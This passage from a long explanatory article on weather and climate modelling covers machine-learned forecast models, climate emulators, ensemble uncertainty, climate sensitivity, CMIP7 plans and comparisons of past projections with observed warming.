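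The adjusted states also improved forecasts from Pangu-Weather. The gain was greatest at four days, when the error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in ERA5, both models should have improved by about the same amount, so much of the adjustment must have offset GraphCast's own errors. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather starts from one state, while GraphCast uses two, and because Pangu-Weather needs the data on a finer grid.

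Vonich and Hakim still took the result to mean that large weather patterns may be predictable for at least a month, with small errors having only a weak influence on large ones. On that view, the lack of fast error growth in learned models is realistic. But their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made them less sure. They kept ERA5's starting states and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 forecasts, using low-rank adaptation, a method that corrects a large network by changing relatively few numbers. Changing 90,112 numbers, about a quarter of one per cent of GraphCast's total, cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. This matched the gain from adjusting the starting state, which contains 10.8 million numbers.

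They then adjusted the starting state and the model together and varied the balance between them. Whatever the balance, the average error over ten days in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface fell by 74 to 80 per cent. A better starting state, a better model or any mixture of the two can therefore produce much the same improvement, so the improvement alone is not enough to tell which was at fault.

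To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, they also tested each change to the starting state in Pangu-Weather. They kept a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it helped only GraphCast, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the resulting reductions in the ten-day average error.

| Adjustment | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
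|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, with the referee | 75% | Not applicable |

With the referee, the gap between the two models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10, so the adjusted starting states were probably closer to the true state of the atmosphere. But both models were trained on ERA5, so they may share errors that the referee cannot detect.

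Combined with an ordinary ERA5 starting state, the adjusted weights improved the forecast by 7 per cent on the first day but made it 9 per cent worse by the fifth. They may fit one particular stretch of weather without making GraphCast a better model. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate adjustment for every day of the forecast, GraphCast's own measure of error fell by 87 per cent, compared with 76 to 80 per cent for the simpler methods. More adjustments thus improve the fit whether or not the weather was predictable. Vonich and Hakim now say that this raises doubts about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

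The result does not overturn the limit of two to three weeks estimated from twin experiments. Even the best-supported gain, the 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, required ten days of weather data that a forecaster would not yet have.

### Extremes and the weeks ahead

Learned models have the most trouble with rare and violent weather, because blurring weakens it and the training data contain few or no examples. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, tested six learned models on land temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had smaller errors than a forecast of the normal temperature for the date, by 8.0 and 5.3 per cent respectively.

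They achieved this partly by forecasting conditions close to normal. Over most of the globe, FuXi's temperatures at this range varied 25 to 75 per cent less than real ones. Its developers trained separate networks for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15, and its maps suddenly lose much of their detail between days 10 and 11, when the last network takes over. During six recent episodes of extreme heat, FuXi's error was 30 per cent larger than usual. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, best matched the pattern and strength of the heat, but ECMWF's physics-based model caught a larger share of the extreme temperatures than any learned model.

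Record-breaking events are harder still to forecast. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that learned models could not reliably forecast "gray swan" tropical cyclones, which are more extreme than any in the training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned ones. Physics-based models have an advantage because their equations hold for storms of any strength, whereas a network has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

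Statistical correction can recover some of the lost intensity when similar events exist. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) show this for Typhoon Saola in 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. Learned models tracked the storm realistically for the first few days but misjudged its strength. A small additional model that estimated the strength from the large-scale conditions in the forecast recovered much of the missing skill.

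Most of the detail that a network blurs at ranges of several weeks cannot be predicted. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) therefore trained a model to predict only the slowly varying part of the weather. One network condenses a week of data on 79 variables into a compact description, and another uses it to predict the next week's description. Training compares this prediction with a description of the week that followed, not with a weather map. Details that are unpredictable from one week to the next do not help reduce the error, so they tend to drop out of the description. Separate networks then convert the description into temperature, rainfall and pressure.

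Dong and Mengaldo compared S2S-JEPA with ECMWF's 101-member ensemble from 102 starting dates between December 2023 and November 2025. ECMWF was clearly better in week 3. By weeks 5 and 6 the two were about equal on pressure and rainfall, and S2S-JEPA was better on temperature, with a correlation of 0.23 in week 6 against 0.18 for ECMWF. Even a correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in weekly temperature, so these forecasts can indicate whether a warm week is more likely than usual, but not what the weather will be during it.

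### Learned climate models

A climate emulator is a neural network trained to imitate a climate model or the recorded climate, then run for simulated years or centuries. According to Beucler and colleagues, one emulator, ACE2, runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. Many learned weather models drift or become unstable after several months, so researchers cannot simply run them for longer to simulate climate. Smaller errors over a few days do not guarantee a more accurate simulated climate, so ACE2's developers also ran five-year simulations throughout training to check its long-run statistics.

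To project climate, a model must also respond correctly to forcing. In AIMIP Phase 1, a joint test of learned atmospheric models, each model simulated 1979 to 2024 with observed sea-surface temperatures as an input. Beucler and colleagues report that several models reproduced the main features of the climate and the effects of El Niño, and that some underestimated the warming trend. The models gave different responses to a uniform increase in sea-surface temperature, a pattern absent from the training data.

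The historical record is poorly suited to separating the effects of carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature, because the two have risen together. Suppose the air warms by aS + bC, where S is the warming of the sea surface and C is the rise in carbon dioxide. If S has equaled C throughout the record, in suitable units, the data determine only the sum a + b. A network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 then fits the past exactly as well as one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. But if the sea warms by one unit while carbon dioxide stays fixed, the first network predicts nine times as much warming of the air as the second.

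Two versions of the ACE emulator got the effect of carbon dioxide wrong in conditions unlike their training data. One was trained on simulations of recent decades. When its developers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, it produced far too little warming. The other, connected to a simple physics-based ocean, was trained on steady climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It correctly reproduced a climate with three times as much, including the heaviest rainfall. But when its developers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, its atmosphere reached the final warm climate in about 90 days, which is much too quickly.

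The ocean cannot warm that fast. Quadrupling carbon dioxide adds about 7.8 watts per square metre, twice the forcing from a doubling. That would warm a layer of water 100 metres deep by about 0.15 °C in 90 days. The training data contained only climates in which the ocean had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide level, and the emulator jumped to one of those climates, violating conservation of energy.

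The developers then added simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random, independently of sea temperature. The new version separated the two effects much better, although it trained on about 25 per cent fewer samples than either of its predecessors. It also handled combinations that were not in its training data. This experiment cannot be done on the real Earth, so the extra data had to come from a physics-based model. Agreement with that model does not show that the response is right for the Earth. Thousands of fast runs could describe the physics-based model's internal variability very well, but they would all share its uncertain cloud feedback.

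## What ensembles of climate models agree and disagree on

To separate chance from model error, climate scientists build ensembles in three ways.

| What differs between runs | What the spread shows | What all the runs share |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Internal variability | Parameters and model structure |
| The parameters | The effect of uncertain parameter values | Model structure |
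| The whole model | Differences in structure, mixed with parameters and chance | Errors common to all the models |

In an initial-condition ensemble, modellers run one model many times under the same emissions and change only the starting state. A temperature change of 10⁻¹⁴ °C, about the size of a computer's rounding error, is enough to make the runs diverge. According to *A range of outcomes* (Deser and Phillips, 2023), the starting state stops affecting the atmosphere within about a month, and the ocean within a few years to a couple of decades. After that, any difference between runs is internal variability. Averaging the runs cancels most of it and leaves the forced response. A few runs are enough to detect the forced change in the ocean's heat content, but detecting changes in wind patterns or extremes may take 20 to 30.

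A perturbed-parameter ensemble also uses one model, but modellers change numbers such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth and colleagues, 2005) reports more than 2,000 simulations of a Met Office model, which volunteers ran on their home computers. Some versions that matched the present climate about as well as other models of the time warmed by less than 2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, and others by more than 11 °C. Evidence from past climates makes the highest values very unlikely, but the experiment shows that a good match with today's average climate is weak evidence that a model predicts future warming correctly.

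The largest multi-model ensemble is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models. The IPCC's 2013 report drew on the project's fifth phase, CMIP5, and its 2021 report drew on the sixth, CMIP6. The models differ in both structure and parameters, and nobody can separate the effects of the two because too few centres have run perturbed-parameter ensembles of their own models.

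### How far trends differ by chance

Deser and Phillips analysed 100 runs of CESM2, an American model with cells about one degree across. All the runs followed the same fairly high emissions path. In the middle 90 per cent of runs, winter temperatures averaged over Europe rose by 0.13 to 0.60 °C per decade from 1972 to 2021. Over fifty years, that is a range of about 0.7 to 3 °C of warming, due to chance alone. The observed warming was 0.36 °C per decade, close to the middle of the range.

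For 2022 to 2071, the forced response is winter warming of 0.3 to 0.6 °C per decade over most of Europe. In one run, the warming stays below 0.5 °C per decade almost everywhere, and Britain and Iceland get colder. In another, parts of western Russia warm by more than 1.3 °C per decade. Chance trends in the winds cause much of this difference. In the warmer runs, air pressure falls near Iceland and rises over the Mediterranean, so stronger westerlies bring mild ocean air inland. In the cooler runs, high pressure over the continent blocks these winds.

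The ratio of the forced trend to the standard deviation of the trends across the runs measures how easily chance could reverse a trend. If the trends follow a bell curve, 69 per cent of runs have a trend in the same direction as the forced one when the ratio is 0.5, 84 per cent when it is 1, and 98 per cent when it is 2. Over the next fifty years, the ratio exceeds 2 across 97 per cent of Europe for winter temperature, but across only 2 per cent for winter rain and snow. Winters get wetter in the far north in more than 85 per cent of runs, and drier near the Mediterranean in more than 85 per cent. In between, wetter and drier trends are about equally likely.

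These odds are right only if CESM2 has a realistic amount of internal variability. To estimate the real amount, McKinnon and Deser built synthetic alternative histories from about a century of observations. They removed an estimate of the forced trend and rearranged the remaining fluctuations in time, keeping their size, persistence and spatial patterns. When they tested the method on model runs whose true variability they knew, its estimates were accurate to within 10 to 20 per cent in most places.

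By this standard, CESM2's winter temperature trends vary 20 to 40 per cent too much in Scandinavia, Germany and Poland, and 20 to 40 per cent too little near the Mediterranean and Black Seas. CESM2 may also overstate future forced warming, since *Radiative and Dynamical Controls on the Land-Ocean Warming Contrast in Climate Models* (2026) lists it among the models that warm most when carbon dioxide doubles.

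Chance also changes how the weather in distant places is connected. *Network science disentangles internal climate variability in global spatial dependence structures* (Ray, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) links places whose summer temperatures vary together, using 72 runs of one model and 50 of another. For 2020 to 2049, some runs had many links longer than 10,000 kilometres and others had few. By 2070 to 2099 long links were less common, which Ray and colleagues interpret as a loss of predictability. But the change was statistically significant in only one of the two models, and the interpretation relies on the conjecture that long links make temperature easier to predict.

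Some internal variability is predictable for a while. Deser and Phillips put the usual limit at one to two years for El Niño, five years for the slow swings of the Pacific and ten years for those of the Atlantic. Beyond that, even a perfect model could not predict which of the 100 futures will occur.

### Chance in a world 3 °C warmer

Warming can change the size of the chance fluctuations as well as the average. In *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models*, Gruber, Funk and colleagues (2026) measured this for the water balance (rainfall minus the evaporation that the temperature would allow) of Spain and Portugal. They used 50 runs of a Canadian regional model with 12-kilometre cells. Each run's value for a given place and month is the sum of a part shared by all the runs, which includes the model's systematic errors, and a chance part with variance σ². Subtracting one run from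 another removes the shared part, so the average squared difference is 2σ², as in a saturated twin experiment.

For 1991 to 2020, σ is about 1.59 millimetres a day. It is half that in July and August, when it hardly ever rains, about a third higher from November to February, and roughly double on the northern coast. For 2037 to 2066, when the model's world is 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, σ falls from 1.52 to 1.48. The average size of the chance fluctuations is therefore almost unchanged, although they grow by more than 50 per cent in some places and shrink by a similar amount in others.

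Gruber and colleagues checked the method by replacing one run of each pair with ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of conditions on land, after removing the systematic difference between the two. The seasonal and spatial patterns matched closely. The size was 1.53 in 1991 and 1.47 in 2020, compared with 1.59 in the model. The regional model contributes part of the variance in this comparison, and removing that part leaves about 1.47 and 1.33, or 7 and 16 per cent less than the model. Some of that gap may be chance, because there is only one real history to compare with.

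The dates also depend on the model. This one reaches 3 °C of warming around 2050 under very high emissions, whereas the IPCC's best estimate for 2041 to 2060 under a similar path is 2.4 °C.

### Splitting the uncertainty

In 2009, the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton proposed a way to compare the sources of uncertainty in a projection. They wrote the total variance as a sum:

T = M + I + S

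M is the variance between models, I is internal variability, and S is the variance between emissions scenarios. Most models had supplied only one run, so Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated it as the forced response. They estimated I from the fluctuations around the curves, M from the differences between the models' curves, and S from the differences between the average results for each scenario.

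Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the calculation with newer models. The table gives the shares for ten-year average temperatures in CMIP6, calculated at each location and then averaged over the globe.

| Decade | Internal variability | Differences between models | Choice of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
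| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Internal variability stays about the same size throughout, but its share of the variance shrinks because the differences between models and between scenarios grow. The sequence is similar for global mean temperature. Internal variability matters most in the early years, then differences between models, and from about mid-century the choice of scenario.

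For local rainfall, the choice of scenario matters little in most places, even at the end of the century, because the forced change is small compared with the disagreement between models and the swings from decade to decade. For winter rain near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for more than 70 per cent of the variance in the 2090s. For summer rain in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, it accounts for between 40 and 80 per cent in the first half of the century, depending on which model is used to estimate it. By the end of the century, differences between models are the largest source of variance in Sahel summer rain.

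These are shares of variance, and the width of a projection's range is proportional to the square root of the variance. *What to expect when you're expecting a better climate model* reports that model error causes about 30 per cent of the variance in projected summer temperatures in southern Europe. A perfect model would therefore leave √0.7, or 84 per cent, of the width, narrowing the range by only 16 per cent. For Seattle's winter rain, a perfect model and perfect knowledge of future emissions would together narrow the range by at most 16 per cent.

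Large ensembles also exposed a flaw in the original method. A natural swing that lasts decades bends the fitted curve, so the method counts it as a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues tested this by treating the runs of a single model as if they came from different models. Any difference the method found between them was therefore false, and it made up about 10 per cent of the variance for global temperature around 2020, 25 per cent for global rainfall, and up to 50 per cent for temperature over the British Isles. When they used large ensembles instead of fitted curves, the share of variance attributed to differences between models fell from 59 to 34 per cent for local rainfall in the fourth decade.

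The share of variance attributed to scenarios depends on which scenarios people choose, because nobody assigns probabilities to them. Scenarios accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in projections for 2045 to 2054 in CMIP5, but 26 per cent in CMIP6. The share fell partly because the CMIP5 scenarios began to diverge in 2006 and the CMIP6 ones in 2015. CMIP6 models also disagreed more about how much the planet will warm.

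### Climate sensitivity and the hot models

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, or F/B in the energy balance. It ranges from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5 models and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6 models, the widest range of any model generation. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the true value was very likely between 2 and 5 °C.

Models disagree about both F and B. At a CMIP meeting in March 2026, Shiv Priyam Raghuraman of the University of Illinois argued that some of the disagreement about F should not exist. About half of the spread in the models' effective forcing comes from the immediate effect of carbon dioxide on radiation, before the atmosphere adjusts (CMIP, 2026). Physicists know that effect much more precisely than the models reproduce it, so better radiation schemes could remove part of the spread.

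The disagreement about B is harder to remove. *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback* (2026) compares atmosphere models that all used the same sea-surface temperatures. Their values of B still had a standard deviation of 0.43. That is a third of 1.3, the value of B obtained by dividing the IPCC's best estimate of F by its best estimate of the eventual warming. About half of the variance came from differences between the models, and most of the rest came from chance fluctuations and land temperatures.

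Clouds are the main reason for the spread among models, especially low clouds, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many clouds over the Southern Ocean contain both ice and liquid droplets that are below freezing point. As such a cloud warms, droplets replace some of the ice. Droplets are smaller and more numerous than ice crystals, so the cloud reflects more sunlight and slows the warming. If a model's clouds contain too little ice to begin with, the model underestimates this effect.

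Small changes to a model's cloud scheme can alter its climate sensitivity. CESM2 had a sensitivity above 5 °C and simulated a last ice age much colder than the geological evidence indicates. In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) removed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals and shortened the time step of the cloud scheme. The sensitivity fell to about 4 °C, and the model still reproduced the warming of the twentieth century, so that warming alone could not distinguish the two versions.

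CMIP6 contained enough "hot models", which warm too fast, to raise the average projection. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore combined the models with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity to project global temperature, instead of using the plain average. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in the journal *Nature* that many other researchers were still averaging all the models. They suggested leaving out the hot models, or describing impacts at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, instead of at a given date.

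Describing impacts by warming level works well when they depend mainly on global temperature. Lehner and colleagues found that CMIP6 models disagreed more than CMIP5 models about global rainfall at a given date, but just as much at a given level of warming. The CMIP6 models still disagreed slightly more about temperature over the British Isles at a given level of warming.

One can also keep all the models and give the hot ones less weight. Lehner and colleagues used a formula from Hawkins and Sutton:

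w = 1 / (x_obs + |x − x_obs|)

Here x is a model's warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and x_obs is the observed trend. The cooling effect of air pollution changed little over that period, so the trend mostly reflects greenhouse gases. If the observed trend is 0.2 °C per decade, a model that matches it gets a weight of 5. A model that warms by 0.35 °C per decade gets 2.9, more than half as much. Even this mild weighting brought the CMIP6 projections closer to those of CMIP5.

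Across CMIP6 models, recent trends correlate at 0.79 with warming over the whole century, so past trends are informative but leave over a third of the variance unexplained. Future warming may also follow a different regional pattern, which would change B.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) uses a more formal method that weights each model by how well it accounts for the data. Any such method has the limitation that Frigg and colleagues saw in averaging over models, which is that all the available models may be wrong.

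### CMIP7

The next generation of climate model runs, CMIP7, is under way. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 modelling centres to take part, with the first data due by summer 2026 and most of the rest by the end of the year. *All things CMIP7* (2026), from EERIE, a European project on ocean eddies, records a seminar on 16 November about results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. The IPCC's next assessment will use a fast-tracked subset of the experiments.

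The CMIP7 shares will be hard to compare with earlier ones because a narrower set of scenarios will reduce the scenario share whether or not the models improve. The scenario designers dropped the highest emissions path of CMIP6, which they now consider implausible given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. They also dropped the lowest paths, which real emissions have already overshot. Warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new highest path, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

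The other change concerns carbon dioxide, whose concentration in the air modellers prescribed in most earlier runs. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) asks centres to prescribe emissions instead, if they can. Each model must then calculate how much carbon the land and ocean absorb, and their estimates also differ. A wider spread in the CMIP7 projections would not necessarily mean the models had become worse, because the runs will include an uncertainty that most earlier ones left out.

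### Would kilometre-scale models settle the matter?

Palmer and Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, argued in *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change* (2019) that gradually refining today's models will not be enough. The models' errors in regional climate are often as large as the changes they project, and many of these errors come from parameterised storms, clouds and ocean eddies. A model with grid cells a few kilometres wide can calculate the airflow in a thunderstorm directly. Palmer and Stevens proposed an international programme to build such models, because no single country's climate centre has enough computing power.

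Climate computing has advanced quickly. In *nextGEMS*, Segura and colleagues (2025) ran two global models from 2020 to 2049 with cells of about 10 kilometres in the atmosphere and 5 in the ocean. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1km Resolution*, Klocke and colleagues (2025) used cells of 1.25 kilometres and simulated about 146 days for each day of computing on one of the world's largest supercomputers. At that speed, a run from 2026 to 2100 would take just over six months, and an ensemble of 50 such runs, one after another, would take about 26 years.

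Those 50 runs would show the model's internal variability but not whether its climate sensitivity is right. *What to expect when you're expecting a better climate model* argues that a single kilometre-scale model would add one more estimate of climate sensitivity, with no way to tell whether it was better than the others. Estimating the model error would take perhaps 10 to 20 such models, preferably built by independent centres. The blog post argues that using such a model to forecast the next season or decade is more promising, because forecasters would soon learn whether the model was better.

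Finer cells would help most where differences between models outweigh chance, and the Sahel late in the century is a good candidate. They would hardly narrow the range of projections near Seattle. Kilometre-scale models would still have to parameterise droplets and ice crystals, which can strongly affect climate sensitivity, as the CESM2 example shows. The carbon cycle would also stay uncertain.

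Regional climate models add detail to a coarse global model by simulating one area with cells of about 12 kilometres. The global model supplies the weather at the edges. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) shows two regional models producing considerably different rainfall from the same global model on the same day. They can differ because the weather at the edges does not fully determine the weather inside, and because each regional model has its own parameterisations. The added detail therefore depends partly on chance and partly on the choice of regional model, which is a new source of disagreement.

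Effenberger and Knutti (2026), in *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections*, measured how much global and regional models each contribute to the projections. They compared 1995–2004 with 2045–2054 under high emissions, using 31 pairings of six global and six regional models for the Alps and nearby areas. For each place and season, they wrote a pairing's result as the sum of the overall average, an effect of the global model, an effect of the regional model, and a remainder.

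The global models caused more of the spread in projected wind speed changes everywhere except near the mountains. The regional models caused more of the spread in projected sunlight changes in spring and summer, and the global models caused more in autumn and winter. The pairings disagreed on whether wind speed and sunlight would increase or decrease. Each pairing supplied only one run, and runs of a single pairing differed substantially even in their ten-year averages, so some of the spread that the analysis attributes to the models is chance. A finer regional model can improve Alpine winds, but it cannot correct the large-scale winds it receives from the global model.

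### When models share errors

An average of many models is better than a single model only if their errors differ enough to cancel. Effenberger and Knutti note that models come in families with similar structures and biases, which can make an ensemble's projections look more certain than they are. Modelling centres borrow code from one another. For example, NorESM, a Norwegian model among the six global ones in Effenberger and Knutti's study, was developed from the same American model as CESM2. Centres also use similar cell sizes and tune their models to many of the same observations.

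Suppose each of N models has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Then

error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

spread between the models = σ√(1 − ρ)

If the models were independent, we could estimate the error of their average as the spread divided by √N. The table compares this estimate with the actual error for 30 models, in units of σ.

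| Correlation of errors | Spread between models | Estimated error of the average | Actual error of the average | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.6 |

As the models become more alike, their spread shrinks while the error of their average grows. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 30 models is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that number above 3.3. Nobody can yet measure the correlation for errors in projected warming, because the future climate has not been observed.

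Agreement is stronger evidence when it has a known physical cause or when other kinds of evidence support it. Models agree that the planet will warm, and energy-balance calculations give the same result without simulating weather. The models' agreement about winds has less independent support. According to Deser and Phillips, greenhouse gases have only a small effect on mid-latitude winds in current models compared with internal variability. But the signal-to-noise paradox in seasonal forecasts suggests that models' winds respond too weakly to the ocean. If they also respond too weakly to greenhouse gases, some of the wind trends that look like chance in the 100 runs of CESM2 would be part of the forced response, and other models would be wrong in the same direction.

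## Climate projections checked against events, and the local detail they offer

Climate models can agree because they share an error, so comparing their projections with what later happened is stronger evidence. Researchers have published projections of global temperature since about 1970, and many are now old enough to check.

### Fifty years of global temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's year of publication to 2017, or to the year the projection ended. Modellers often tune their models to match past warming, but they could not have tuned these to temperatures that had not yet occurred.

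A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made two comparisons. One was simply of warming over time. The other was of warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the increase in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The result is lower than the eventual warming F/B, because the ocean is still taking up heat. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent range for the difference between them included zero.

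| Comparison | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The best-known projection in the test comes from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. Its middle scenario, which they called the most plausible, projected 54 per cent more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than in reality, mainly because the modellers expected more methane and halocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) than were present. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model was about 21 per cent too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

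Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no warming. The average was 0.69 both for warming over time and for warming per unit of forcing, so the typical error was about 31 per cent of the error from forecasting no warming. Correcting for forcing lowered the scores of some projections from the 1970s. Their models ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, so they gave too much warming per unit of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so they had too little forcing. The two errors roughly cancelled in the projections of warming over time. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing.

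In a blog post at RealClimate (2019), the team wrote that the results should raise confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Mitchell's projection shows that a model can match the temperature for the wrong reasons. The 17 projections are also not fully independent tests, since five of them come from two papers by Hansen's group. But the projections from 1990 onwards did well on both comparisons, and only one of the 17, from 1971, gave too little warming for its forcing. This is good evidence that models of this kind can project the global average temperature a few decades ahead, provided that the forcing is right.

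### The record warmth of 2023 to 2026

The planet has since become much warmer. According to Scientific American, the European Union's Copernicus climate service put 2023 at 1.48 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900, 2024 at 1.6 °C and 2025 at 1.47 °C. In *State of the climate*, a January review for the website Carbon Brief, Hausfather (2026) compared the average of eight temperature records with 37 CMIP6 models under a middle emissions path. Observations had mostly run slightly below the models' average for two decades, but they were slightly above it in 2024 and almost equal to it in 2025.

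That average includes the hot models, so matching it is not reassuring. The IPCC's own projection gives those models less weight, and observed temperatures from 2023 to 2025 were above its central estimate, though generally within its range.

Forecasters who predict each year's temperature in advance were notably too low for 2023 and, to a lesser extent, for 2024. In 2023 the record warmth began well before that year's El Niño had peaked, which made it hard to explain. Hausfather attributes the warmth of 2023 to 2025 to a combination of causes:

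- Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising.
- Ships and Chinese industry emitted less sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight.
- El Niño raised the 2024 average by about 0.12 °C, and the cooler Pacific that followed lowered the 2025 average by about 0.05 °C.
- The Sun was near the peak of its 11-year cycle.

Researchers initially suspected that the Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022 had contributed to the warmth, because it put a great deal of water vapour into the upper atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that the eruption had probably cooled the planet slightly in 2023 and 2024, by about 0.03 °C. Berkeley Earth, a research group that keeps one of the temperature records, estimated that greenhouse gases and natural variation alone had less than a 1 in 100 chance of producing three years this warm. That supports the case for another cause, such as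 cleaner air. But researchers put this explanation together after the event from several uncertain contributions, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

Part of the warmth probably reflects a faster underlying trend. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The trend since the 1970s had been about 0.2 °C per decade. Hausfather notes that models project a speed-up of about this size if greenhouse gas emissions keep growing while sulphur pollution falls.

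An El Niño on course to be the strongest on record is an obvious extra cause of warmth in 2026. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) put the January to September average at about 1.47 °C. Hausfather's November update to *State of the climate* (2026) projected about 1.52 °C for the whole year, with a 67 per cent chance of being warmer than 2024. November then averaged 2.05 °C in ERA5, the first month above 2 °C in a record that starts in 1940, though other temperature records may put it slightly lower. Hausfather's *The first month above 2C* (2026) explains that the warmest month of each earlier big El Niño was about 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the long-term trend, while November was 0.59 °C above it. A spike as large as the 2016 El Niño's, added to today's trend, would have produced about 1.9 °C.

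A month or even three years of data cannot confirm or refute a climate projection, because nobody can predict decades ahead which years will have El Niño. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for comparing trends. A simple calculation supports this. If yearly temperatures vary independently around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the 95 per cent uncertainty in the measured trend is ±0.22 °C per decade over 10 years, ±0.12 over 15 years and ±0.04 over 30 years. With a true trend of 0.2 °C per decade, ten years of data could show no warming, or twice the real rate. Warm and cool years also tend to cluster, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

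### Where models and observed trends differ

Global average temperature is the easiest quantity to project, because it follows from the planet's energy balance. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 aspects of climate that researchers had compared with models in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. They classed ten as successes, including global temperature, the total water vapour in the air and the expansion of the tropics. Seven more came with reservations, such as models getting the direction right but not the size. Four were too uncertain to judge, and the other six were discrepancies.

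| Aspect of climate | Most models | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of the tropical Pacific | East warms more than west | West has warmed more than east |
| Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951 | Little or no strengthening | Stronger, with effects on European rain and snow |
| Summer high pressure over Greenland | No recent increase | More frequent |
| Summers in western and central Europe | Less warming, drying and extreme heat | Faster warming and drying, more extreme heat |
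| Moisture in the air near the ground in dry regions | Rises as the air warms | No rise on average |
| Southern Ocean since 1979 | Surface warms and sea ice shrinks | Slight cooling, and more ice until recent years |

The tropical Pacific is the most prominent case. Simpson and colleagues measured how the temperature difference between west and east changed from 1979 to 2023. Only one of 495 model runs showed a trend as large as their best estimate of the real one, and 20 reached the lowest value that the observations allow. The error matters far from the Pacific because the pattern of sea temperature influences winds, clouds and rain around the world. Models also warm the eastern Pacific too much, which probably makes them overestimate the rate of global warming.

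Researchers have two main explanations for the error. Models may start with the wrong average temperatures and winds in the Pacific, or they may miss a cooling influence from the Southern Ocean. Experiments give some support to both. In one model, finer grid cells in the atmosphere and ocean reduced the error, although nobody has fully explained why.

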